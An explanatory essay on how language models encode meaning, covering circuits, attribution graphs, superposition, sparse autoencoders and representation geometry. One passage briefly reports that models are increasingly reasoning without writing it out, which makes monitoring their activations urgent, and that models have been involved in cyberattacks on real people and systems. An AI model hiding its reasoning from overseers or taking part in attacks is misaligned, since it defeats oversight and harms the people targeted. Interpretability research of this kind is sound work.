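# Circuits, Geometry and Compression as Accounts of Meaning in Language Models

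## What would count as explaining how a language model encodes meaning?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that might come next. Developers train it by adjusting billions of numerical weights until those probabilities fit a very large body of text. Nobody writes grammar rules or dictionary definitions into it. Trained models can still translate, summarise and answer questions, so something inside them must track at least part of what words and sentences mean. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to find out what that something is. They explain meaning in three main ways: they trace the parts of a model that carry out a computation (circuits), describe how its internal states are arranged in space (geometry), or measure what information it keeps and discards (compression).

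"Meaning" has to come apart before anyone can explain it, because an account of one aspect may leave another untouched. Six aspects matter here:

- Category and similarity: robins and sparrows are both birds, and a mug is more like a cup than like a lamp.
- Typicality, or how good an example of a category people judge an item to be: a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is.
- Change with context: "bank" means one thing beside a river and another beside a cash machine.
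- Combination: "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words, and a stone lion is not a lion.
- Inference: anyone who knows that Rex is a dog can conclude that Rex is an animal, but not the other way round.
- Reference and truth: "the kettle is on the stove" is about a particular kettle, and it is false if that kettle is in the cupboard.

Everyday explanations of a model's mistakes already rely on these distinctions. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, imagines a model that wrongly rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher might suggest that the model took "waltzes" for a verb, failing to adjust the word to its context. In a second example, a model reads that the doctor told the patient "she was unwell" and answers that the patient was unwell. When "she" is changed to "he", it answers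 that the doctor was unwell. Perhaps the model represents doctors as male. Both explanations sound reasonable, but neither can be true or false until someone defines what it means for a network to treat a word as a verb or a doctor as a man.

### From tokens to vectors

Most large language models are transformers, a type of network that handles text as a sequence of tokens. A token is a word or a fragment of one, so that "Dursley" may become "Durs" and "ley". The model looks each token up in a table and retrieves a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. That vector is the starting state of the token's residual stream, the running vector to which every layer of the transformer adds its output. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update at layer ℓ as

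h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Δ(attention) + Δ(MLP)

where h(ℓ) is the token's vector after that layer. A layer can only add. It can cancel something that an earlier layer added, but it has no way to wipe the vector and start afresh.

Attention heads bring information from one word to another. At each position in the text, a head compares the vector there with the vectors at that position and all earlier ones, and turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one. It then uses these weights to mix the vectors, passes the mixture through its own matrix, and adds the result to the current position. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately (*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, 2026). Each of its many neurons multiplies the incoming vector by its input weights, passes the result through a nonlinear function (a common one, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero), and uses the resulting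 number to scale its own output vector. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a common reading, that the input weights detect a pattern and the output vector is what the model adds when the pattern is present. MLPs hold about two thirds of a model's parameters, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026).

After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a normalising function converts the scores into probabilities. Any meaning the model has must therefore be in these vectors and the operations on them. An activation is the set of numbers a model computes at one point. A representation is an activation pattern that carries information about something in a form that later computation can use.

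### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Single neurons are mostly the wrong place to look for a property such as "this word is a noun". *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, reports a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic. *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, by the computer scientist David Bau (2024), describes an alternative view that Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart proposed in the 1980s, in which many neurons together encode each concept and each neuron helps encode many concepts. On that view, finding how a model encodes a property requires examining the whole vector of neuron activations.

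Hence the notion of a feature, a property that researchers think the model represents, often as a direction in activation space. The classic illustration comes from word vectors that predate transformers. Subtract the vector for "Spain" from the vector for "Madrid", add the difference to "France", and the result lands close to "Paris". The difference behaves like a direction for "capital of". Bricken and colleagues generalise the idea and write an activation as a sum of such directions:

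x ≈ b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Here x is the activation, b is a vector that is the same for every input, dᵢ is a unit vector in the direction of feature i, and fᵢ is a number that measures how strongly that feature is active.

Suppose the space has two dimensions and the features are "is written in French" and "mentions a dog". Let b = (1, 1), let the French direction be (1, 0), and let the dog direction be (0.6, 0.8). A French text that mentions dogs often might have a French value of 2 and a dog value of 5. Its activation is then (1, 1) + 2(1, 0) + 5(0.6, 0.8) = (6, 5). If we subtract b and measure how far the remainder extends along the French direction, we get 5 instead of 2. The excess, called interference, arises because the dog direction has a component of 0.6 along the French direction and so contributes 5 × 0.6 = 3. With two features in two dimensions, we can still recover the right values by solving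 two equations in two unknowns. With more features than dimensions, there are fewer equations than unknowns, so the equations alone don't determine the values.

Superposition is the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Nelson Elhage and colleagues, demonstrated the effect in very small networks. It works when features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs. In a one-dimensional version of the example with b set to zero, French can point up (+1) and dog can point down (−1). A text with French at strength 3 and no dogs gives 3, and an English text with dogs at strength 2 gives −2. Reading positive numbers as French and negative numbers as dog recovers both values exactly. A French text about dogs, with the same strengths, gives 3 − 2 = 1, so the French reading is too low and the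 dog reading is zero. If such texts are rare, the loss is small. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), Shi, Li and colleagues state the general result that, as two features become sparser, a ReLU readout recovers nearly all the variation in both from one dimension, while a purely linear readout leaves at least half of it unexplained.

Researchers dispute whether large trained models store features this way. Shi and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons alone don't settle the question, because a network's features could be at right angles to each other without lining up with individual neurons.

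Nobody knows a real model's directions in advance, so researchers estimate them by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Its encoder turns an activation into a long list of feature values, most of them zero, and its decoder multiplies each value by a learned direction and sums the results, as in the equation above. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt activation and total feature activity. Bricken and colleagues applied SAEs to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, using 8 billion activations and dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 directions. They took no position on whether models are in some deep sense made of features or features are just a convenient description.

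### Reading a state and changing it

Suppose a researcher suspects that some layer encodes whether a sentence is positive or negative in tone. The researcher can collect activations for sentences of both kinds, train a small classifier (a probe) on them, and check its accuracy on sentences it hasn't seen. High accuracy means that the activations carry the information. However, a powerful enough probe can learn the task by itself, in which case its accuracy reflects its own capacity, so careful studies compare it with a probe trained on randomised labels. Even with this control, Davies and Khakzar (2024) point out in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, probing measures which properties can be predicted from an activation and leaves open whether the model uses them.

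To find that out, researchers change the state and watch the output. Ablation replaces a component's output with zero or with its average over a set of reference texts. The average is usually better because later parts of the model may depend on the component's ordinary level of output, and a zero can push the model into states it never normally enters.

Activation patching is more precise. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe it as three runs of the model. Researchers run the original prompt and save its activations, run an altered prompt that lacks the relevant signal, then repeat one of the two runs with a single component's activation swapped in from the other. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, swapping in one MLP output flips a prediction from "Italy" to "France". Putting an activation from the altered run into the original run tests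 whether the component is necessary, and the reverse swap tests whether it is sufficient. Researchers can also push the model's activations along a feature's direction. When Anthropic's researchers strengthened an SAE feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge when answering unrelated questions.

Interventions can also mislead. Davies and Khakzar describe experiments that erased every linear trace of a property at one layer, but a probe could often find the property again at a later layer. More thorough erasure tends to damage other information, which makes it hard to tell which loss changed the model's behaviour. Other components sometimes compensate for a missing one, so an ablation that has no effect doesn't prove that the component did nothing in the intact model. An ablation that has a large effect shows that the component contributes, but doesn't rule out that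 something else does the same work.

### Three accounts and the questions they answer

Davies and Khakzar sort research on the internals of models into two kinds. Semantic interpretation studies which properties a model learns to represent and how these contribute to its behaviour. Algorithmic interpretation studies which operations the model performs on those representations. Their scheme draws on David Marr, who held that one can describe an information-processing system by its goal, by its representations and algorithm, or by its physical implementation. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) explain Marr's levels with a cash register. Its goal is addition. It may represent numbers in decimal, binary or Roman numerals, and with decimals it can add the last digits first and carry. It can be built from gears or silicon. Davies and Khakzar's two kinds of interpretation both belong to the middle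 level, but they are separate because someone could know that the cash register stores decimal digits without knowing which steps it uses to add them, or vice versa.

Researchers answer the algorithmic question by finding circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's parts and their connections that together produce a particular behaviour. As a working definition, Makou and colleagues count a small part of the network as a circuit for a task if, running alone, it does the task nearly as well as the whole model or at least keeps much of that ability. The induction circuit, one of the first found in transformers, continues repeated text. Given "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", it finds the earlier "Durs" and makes the token that followed it, "ley", more likely to come next.

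Geometry belongs on the semantic side. It describes which of a model's states for different inputs are close together, which differ along a common direction, and which form a line or a loop. This is an appealing way to think about similarity and typicality because people already describe them in terms of distance, but the results depend on how one measures distances and angles. Bau contrasts *Toy Models of Superposition*, where the directions of independent features are not at right angles because too many features share the space, with work by Park, Choe and Veitch, who argue that the right angles reappear if one measures angles with a formula suited to the model's output vocabulary. Two researchers who use different measures can therefore look at the same activations and disagree about which meanings are unrelated.

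Compression raises a question of quantity that Davies and Khakzar's pair does not cover, namely how much of the input the model keeps and how much it needs to keep. In one sense of the word, the model compresses its input. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) treats overlapping features this way: the overlap gives the model extra capacity but causes interference. The paper adopts a measure from Elhage and colleagues that divides the sum of the squared weights by the number of dimensions. For the one-dimensional French-and-dog network, this gives (1² + (−1)²)/1, or two features per dimension. The information bottleneck sets an ideal for this kind of compression. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes the best representation for a task as one that contains all the task-relevant information in the input and nothing else. Its example is a rat looking for food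 in a maze, which has no use for the texture of the walls until it wants to climb out. Because relevance depends on the task, it is hard to be sure that any given detail is irrelevant to a system that must predict any text.

In the other sense, a researcher compresses the model by finding a short description of what the network does. The minimum description length principle (MDL) makes this aim exact: the best description is the one that takes the fewest bits. Success in one sense doesn't guarantee success in the other. A zip file of a text, for example, is heavily compressed, but its raw contents are unreadable. Similarly, a model that packed its concepts very efficiently might be hard to describe briefly for that very reason. SAEs involve both senses, because researchers use them to describe briefly, with a few active features per input, what may be the model's own packing.

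### Four tests for an explanation

Harding takes three conditions from the philosophy of cognitive science for saying that an activation pattern represents a property: it carries information about the property, the system uses that information in its task, and it could in principle misrepresent. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, argue in addition that good explanations earn their keep by predicting behaviour in new circumstances. That makes four tests for any proposed account of how a model encodes meaning:

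1. The information is present in the model's activations.
2. The model uses it.
3. The account holds on new inputs.
4. The account specifies what would count as the model getting the meaning wrong.

The presence of information is the easiest thing to establish, but it explains little on its own. Baker and colleagues note that if any statistical dependence counted as representation, a person's heart rate would represent their excitement. They also distinguish between containing information and having it in a usable format. The signals leaving the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but it is so tangled that the brain has to process the signals further before a simple readout could extract it. Anyone who claims that information is present should therefore say what kind of readout was used to find it. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a scale from presence in an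 activation to an explanation of the network's computation, and a successful probe ranks near the bottom.

Showing that a model uses a representation requires an intervention. If a model answers the doctor question using a representation of gender, editing that representation should change the answer. But this test can be too easy to pass. Geiger and colleagues discuss a 2025 theorem by Sutter and others, which shows that if researchers may translate between a network's states and an algorithm's variables in any way, however convoluted, then under mild assumptions every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it. The required translations proved very hard to find in practice, but the theorem means that a match between a network and an algorithm under intervention is good evidence only when the translation is reasonably constrained or the match extends to cases not used to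 find it.

New inputs can test an explanation. Geiger and colleagues imagine a child who can tell whether two shapes match in the same way that two faces do. If the child does this by making two judgements of sameness and then comparing them, the child should also manage with arrows in place of faces, and failure would be evidence against that explanation. Makou and colleagues ran a similar test on language models. They extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five models, using tokens from bands of rare to common words. The circuits for different bands looked different but were largely interchangeable when run on one another's inputs. In all but the smallest model, a core common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. If the researchers had compared only the wiring, they might have reported separate mechanisms for rare and common words. *Toward a Theory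 of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) argues that the field has no coherent theory of when a finding from one model should carry over to others.

The test about error is the most contested. Baker and colleagues give the case of a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image. The person's visual states carry as much information about the scene as anyone else's, yet the person reaches left for an object on the right. To identify that mistake, we have to say what the visual state is supposed to stand for, as well as what information it carries. In the "waltzes" case, an account on which a certain activation pattern stands for "verb" implies that the pattern is an error when it occurs on a noun, and predicts that correcting the pattern will tend to correct the verdict. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes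 the possibility of misrepresentation a condition of representation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps conditions close to Harding's on information and use but drops this one, arguing that representation and misrepresentation by themselves explain neither success nor failure.

That objection may well be right about what a representation is. But an account of meaning must also distinguish correct from incorrect uses of words, a distinction any speaker knows. The standard of correctness differs between aspects of meaning. For typicality, it might be how people rate robins and penguins as examples of birds. For inference, it is whether the conclusion follows. For "the kettle is on the stove", it is where the kettle is, which is a fact outside the model's activations.

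## What do circuits show about meaning?

Circuit research starts from a behaviour narrow enough to score and works backwards to the parts of the model that produce it. The best-known early example uses the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". English speakers expect "Mary" next, and GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019, also ranks "Mary" above "John". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022) traced how the model does this and called the task indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave".

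The test sentences came from 15 templates, filled in with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 sentences, the model gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average gap between the scores was 3.56, and a gap of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John" (e^3.56 ≈ 35). *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only about 80% for the same model on the same task. The difference may be because choosing between two names is easier than choosing among all possible next words.

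Three steps are enough to solve the task: find the names (Mary, John, John), discard any name that occurs twice, and output the remaining name. Wang and colleagues found that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads together carry out these steps, and they sorted these heads into seven classes.

| Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first "John" and signal a repeat |
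| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction heads | Use that copy to detect the repeat by another route |
| S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) | Bring the signal to the end of the sentence and steer attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
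| Backup name mover heads | Copy the name to the output if the regular name movers are disabled |

To find these heads, the researchers worked back from the model's output with a method they call path patching. Ordinary activation patching replaces a component's output everywhere it goes, so the effect may pass through any number of later heads. Path patching replaces it only along chosen routes. The researchers ran the Mary sentence but replaced what one head sent directly to the model's output with what the same head produced for a sentence with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". No name repeats in that sentence, so the replacement carries no information about the answer. If the gap between the scores for "Mary" and "John" shrinks sharply, the head was helping the model favor "Mary".

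Three heads near the end of the model, called name movers, stood out. On average, they placed 59% of their attention on the right name. To check that they copy whatever they attend to, the researchers calculated what each head would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five top-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers then looked for the heads that determine where the name movers attend, and found four, called S-inhibition heads.

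A list of parts that matter may still leave out some of the mechanism, so Wang and colleagues set three tests. A circuit is faithful if it does the task as well as the whole model. It is complete if it contains every part the model uses for the task, and minimal if it contains no irrelevant ones. To run the circuit alone, they replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over sentences that had the same template but three unrelated names. Faithfulness isn't enough because a circuit without the backup heads could perform well and still react quite differently from the model when the regular name movers are disabled, which is when the backup heads start to matter. The 26-head circuit did clearly better than a simpler faithful circuit but failed the hardest tests.

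Still, the circuit explains little about meaning. None of the three steps involves giving, drinks or shops, and the same steps would complete "John stole a drink from". This is partly because averaging over sentences with the same template preserves whatever the template contributes, including the information that a name should come next. The circuit therefore explains which name the model outputs, but not why it outputs a name at all. Wang and colleagues also left the MLPs out of their analysis, although the model could no longer do the task when they knocked out all the MLPs after the first.

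### How an attribution graph works

An attention head is a large unit, and knowing that it copies names doesn't reveal what the model represents about the people named. Attribution graphs trace influence between features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) developed the method at Anthropic on an 18-layer model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024.

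The researchers first train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to stand in for the model's MLPs. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing the activation it receives. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features. Researchers label a feature by reading passages in which it is active, so a feature that is active on mentions of Texas is labeled "Texas". The model with these features in place of its MLP neurons is called the replacement model.

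The replacement is imperfect. If an MLP outputs (6, 5) at some token but the features add up to (5.5, 5.2), the error is (0.5, −0.2). For each prompt, the researchers add these errors back as "error nodes" so that the calculation matches the original model's. They also copy the attention patterns from the original model and hold them fixed. Error nodes can influence the answer just as features can, but nobody can interpret them, so their influence indicates how much of the computation remains unexplained.

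With attention fixed, one feature's direct influence on another is its activity multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. If the "Dallas" feature has an activity of 4 and its connection to the "Texas" feature has a weight of 0.5, it adds 2 to the input of "Texas". An attribution graph maps these influences for a single prompt, from the words of the prompt to the predicted token. Because the full graph is too large to read, researchers remove the nodes and connections that contribute little, then manually group features that have related labels and similar roles.

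The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers suppress or strengthen a group of features in the original model and check whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts. They settle the labels and groups before measuring any effects. Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's answer, because their procedure holds the features before a chosen layer at set values, which guarantees some of the predicted changes among features whether or not the graph is right.

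### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it could have memorised a similar sentence. The graph has a path for each. In the two-step path, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals, which Lindsey and colleagues label "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" together promote "Austin". The other path runs directly from "Dallas" to "Austin".

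Interventions in the original model supported the two-step path. When the researchers suppressed "Dallas", "Texas" weakened but "say a capital" barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model continued with something that wasn't a capital. The most telling experiment replaced Texas with California. The researchers ran the prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features stood for California. Then, in the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the answer depended only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, this swap shouldn't have produced Sacramento. Swaps to places that aren't US states needed stronger activation to change the answer.

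The Dallas case shows inference in that the model's answer depends on an intermediate conclusion, Texas, that isn't in the prompt. It also shows combination, since the model builds "the capital of the state containing Dallas" from parts that researchers can change separately. But the inference links two facts about American geography. The experiments don't test whether the model correctly handles inferences like the one from "Rex is a dog" to "Rex is an animal," which is valid whatever the facts about Rex are.

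### "The opposite of small" in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The three graphs are much alike. Features for smallness become active at "small", "petit" or "小", and features for oppositeness at the end of the prompt. Together, the two groups help activate features for largeness. Other features track the language of the prompt and help select a word in that language. Of the 27 features in the groups that the languages share, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 remained in all three graphs after pruning. The languages therefore share more of the active features than of the features that most influence the answer.

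The researchers then changed one ingredient at a time:

- **Operation.** They suppressed the "antonym" features and activated "synonym" features, which they had taken from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the original prompt.
- **Operand.** At the word for "small", they replaced the smallness features with heat features from an English prompt about "hot". The model gave the opposite of "hot", again in the right language.
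- **Language.** They replaced the features that detect the language of the prompt with those for another language. The model gave the opposite of "small" in the new language.

The results in French and Chinese are the most informative, because the transplanted features came from English. If the "synonym" features only promoted the English word "little", the model would have produced "little" in the middle of a French sentence. It did not, so the model seems to represent the operation, the word it applies to and the output language as parts that can vary independently. This is good evidence about how meanings combine. The results also bear on similarity, since words that look nothing alike activate many of the same features.

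To see how general this is, Lindsey and colleagues compared paragraphs on many topics with their translations. They measured overlap as the number of features active on both versions divided by the number active on either. If 40 features are active on the English version, 50 on the French and 30 on both, the overlap is 30/60, or one half. Features at the beginning and end of the model were highly specific to one language, while those in the middle were shared much more. Haiku had more overlap than a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts. English still has a special position in Haiku, where the shared features for largeness often connect more strongly to English words than to words in other languages.

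The swaps required features to be more active than normal. To turn antonyms into synonyms, the researchers set the synonym features to six times their activity in an ordinary synonym prompt, and the answer changed only at about four times that activity or more. The experiment therefore shows that these parts can be manipulated separately, but it is weaker evidence of how much each contributes at normal strength. The graph also has a gap in the middle, because the "antonym" features seem to lead to "large" by changing where attention heads attend, and a method that copies the attention patterns cannot explain that step. Lindsey and colleagues describe this case as a kind of counterexample to their approach. A few months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended attribution graphs to explain attention patterns in terms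 of the features that produce them.

"Small" is also a relative word, since a small elephant is bigger than a large mouse. None of the three prompts attaches it to a noun, so the case doesn't show how the model adjusts "small" to its context. It also doesn't cover typicality, such as whether a mouse is a better example of a small animal than a cat.

It is hard to know how far such cases generalise. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful studies capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They call their examples existence proofs. The Dallas case shows that Haiku can make a two-step inference internally, but not how often it does so when a shortcut is available.

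### Where the labels come from

If someone replaced every label in the antonym graph with a number, the connections and the results of the interventions would remain. Features 17 and 52 together would still lead to feature 80, but nothing in the graph would refer to size. Researchers chose the label "small" after reading passages in which the feature was active, and they already knew what the words in those passages meant. The circuit shows how the model uses the feature, but the further claim that the feature is about smallness rests mostly on when the feature is active.

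That pattern often fits several labels. One of the "Texas" features in the Dallas case is active on text about law and government in Texas. "Texas" is a fair label in a question about state capitals, but the connection to law might matter more in another prompt. Many features at the word "small" seemed to respond just to the word itself, and the researchers picked out the size features because these influenced the answer most. A feature for small size, a feature for the word "small" and its translations, and a feature for adjectives whose opposite is "large" could all be active on nearly the same passages.

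One reply is that a part's content is its role in the computation: what activates it and what it causes. Philosophers have long defended a similar view of human thoughts, called functional role semantics. If this is right, researchers who read passages are only choosing a convenient name for content that is already fixed by the network. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* takes the compatible position that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand.

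A feature's role can tell us more than its label. Haiku has a feature that is active when it adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, as in 36 + 59. Lindsey and colleagues found that the same feature was active on some academic citations, where the model was using addition to predict the year. The journal *Polymer* began in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 36 + 1959, or 1995. When the researchers swapped in a feature for adding two numbers that both end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The passages on their own suggest an odd mixture of arithmetic and bibliography, but the feature's role explains what they have in common. According to preliminary work in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), one part of a feature's role, its connections to later parts of the model, also predicts whether activating it will steer the model's behaviour.

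Role also explains much of what the features mean in the antonym case. The "small" features become active at the word for "small" in each of the three languages. Together with the "antonym" features they lead to words for large, and together with the "synonym" features to other words for small. Role also separates the "antonym" features from the "synonym" features better than direction does. The directions that activate the two groups all point broadly the same way, and the directions in which they write are at most slightly opposed, so it would be hard to guess from the directions alone that the groups have opposite functions.

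The difficulty is that "large" presumably has the mirror-image role, in which adding oppositeness produces a word for small. If we consider only the connections among such features, we could swap "small" and "large" throughout and the pattern would stay much the same. The two features differ in that one becomes active at the word "small" and the other at the word "large". A defender of the reply can count the incoming and outgoing words as part of the role, but then the role begins and ends with words. It can establish that "small" is the opposite of "large" and a translation of "petit". It can't establish that people apply "small" to mice and "large" to elephants, because that is a fact about how the words are used in the world, and the graph contains only what the model computes.

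The reply also makes it hard to say when a feature is in error. We would call it a misfire if the "small" feature were occasionally active at the word "smell". But if the feature's content is its whole role, that role includes the occasional "smell", and the feature correctly stands for "small, or sometimes smell". To call the activation a mistake, we need to pick out part of the role as the proper part, perhaps the part that training reinforced because it improved the model's predictions. That may be reasonable, but it relies on the model's history, which isn't in the circuit.

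*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains why connection weights can mislead researchers about a feature's role. Under superposition, two unrelated features can have a strong connection just because their directions overlap. Such a connection suggests a role even if the two features are never active together on real text. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections went unused over millions of tokens. To separate real connections from accidental ones, researchers have to check which features are active together on real text, or how each connection affects the model's predictions there. Establishing a role therefore requires evidence about when features are active. The role cannot replace that evidence as the source of a label, but it can correct a label based on the passages where the feature is active.

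### The aim of complete decomposition

Some of these difficulties might seem temporary if researchers could eventually analyze a whole model. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), compared this work to reverse-engineering a compiled program, with the network's parameters as the program. If researchers understood the whole program, they could check a label such as "small" against every use of the feature, instead of the few that appear in one graph.

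Two of the leading teams have since moved away from that aim. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reported that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on AI safety problems, measuring progress empirically. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The team had mainly tried to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year, it had shifted towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards new ways to describe what models do at different levels of abstraction.

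One reason Lindsey gives is that models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, which makes it more urgent to monitor activations directly. Models have also been involved in incidents, including cyberattacks on real people and systems, and investigators need to know what was happening inside a model when it acted.

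These reasons concern urgency, and they don't show that complete decomposition is impossible. Lindsey and colleagues had raised other doubts in 2025, writing that a faithful description of Haiku's mechanisms apparently requires an overwhelmingly large causal graph, and that they did not expect cross-layer transcoders to be the best tool in the long run. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, traces the problem further back, to the lack of a clear account of what a circuit is. By contrast, Cammarata argues in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most neurons directly, even in models with trillions of parameters, without first training a second network to untangle them.

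## What does the geometry of representations show about meaning?

Researchers trace a circuit by following one prompt through a model's layers, but they usually study geometry by comparing many inputs at one layer. These comparisons support three claims about meaning: similarity is distance, concepts are directions, and some concepts are curves and surfaces.

### Similarity as distance

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Suppose a model's vectors are (3, 1) for "mug", (4, 2) for "cup" and (1, 3) for "lamp". Mug and cup have a cosine of 14/√200, or about 0.99, and mug and lamp have a cosine of 6/10, or 0.6.

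Comparing two models is harder, because one may have twice as many dimensions as the other and the axes don't correspond. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in neuroscience in 2008, avoids this problem by comparing the distances between items within each system. In the example, the straight-line distances are 1.4 for mug and cup, 2.8 for mug and lamp, and 3.2 for cup and lamp. If people rate the same pairs 2, 7 and 8 for difference, the two lists correlate at above 0.99. The second list could also come from another model or a brain recording. A high correlation means the two systems place the same things close together, though not necessarily for the same reason. A space organised by shape and a space organised by use could both have mugs near cups and far from lamps.

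### Concepts as directions

The distance between two representations also doesn't show how their meanings differ. "King" might be as far from "queen" as from "prince", although the first pair differs in gender and the second in rank. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a model represents concepts like gender and rank as directions, so that the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman".

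Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) formalised the idea in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They noticed that researchers used "linear" in three senses, which they illustrated with gender and language: word pairs such as man/woman and king/queen differ along one shared direction, a linear probe can measure whether a text is in English or French, and adding a vector to the state for "He is the" makes the model favour "queen" over "king".

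The last step of a language model ties these senses together. A model scores each possible next word y by the dot product of the context's vector λ and the word's own vector γ(y), and the word's probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. Therefore

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

Suppose γ(queen) − γ(king) is (0, 2) and γ(woman) − γ(man) is (0, 1). The two differences point in the same direction, so the second coordinate of λ is enough to measure which gender the context favours. Adding (0, 1) to λ multiplies the odds of "queen" against "king" by e², about 7.4, and the odds of "woman" against "man" by e, about 2.7.

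It would be natural to add that unrelated concepts, such as gender and language, should be at right angles. But ordinary angles can't be trusted here. If we double the first coordinate of every word vector and halve the first coordinate of every context vector, all the scores stay the same, and so do the model's predictions. Yet two word vectors at right angles, (1, 1) and (1, −1), become (2, 1) and (2, −1), which are not at right angles. Park and colleagues therefore define a "causal inner product", a way of measuring angles under which concepts that can vary independently come out at right angles. They estimate it from the spread of the whole vocabulary:

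⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

Right angles are also weaker evidence than they seem. In a space of many dimensions, even random vectors are nearly at right angles, as Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. A follow-up by Park's group, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the theory to concepts with no natural opposite, such as "is an animal". It represents a set of categories as a polytope, a flat-sided shape, links the hierarchy of concepts to their geometry, and tests the theory on more than 900 concepts. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* replies that these right angles and polytopes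 appear almost everywhere, including where the theory doesn't predict them. The finding that word pairs for one concept are more parallel than random pairs is better evidence because it makes the right comparison.

A model can read features accurately even if their directions are not at right angles. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes the direction that represents a feature from the direction a probe uses to read it. In the earlier example of a French text about dogs, the French direction was (1, 0), the dog direction was (0.6, 0.8), and the activation minus the constant b was (5, 4). Measuring along the French direction gave 5 when the true value was 2. The probe (1, −0.75) is at right angles to the dog direction, so the dog feature doesn't affect its reading, which is 5 − 3 = 2. The direction that best detects a concept may therefore differ from the one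 that represents it.

Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong hypothesis about linearity, that all features are directions, from a weak one, that some are. Researchers have refuted the strong version with examples such as the circle of months below. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because it allows for features that aren't directions. Lee and colleagues propose to replace these general hypotheses with claims about one feature in one model, at one layer and on one dataset.

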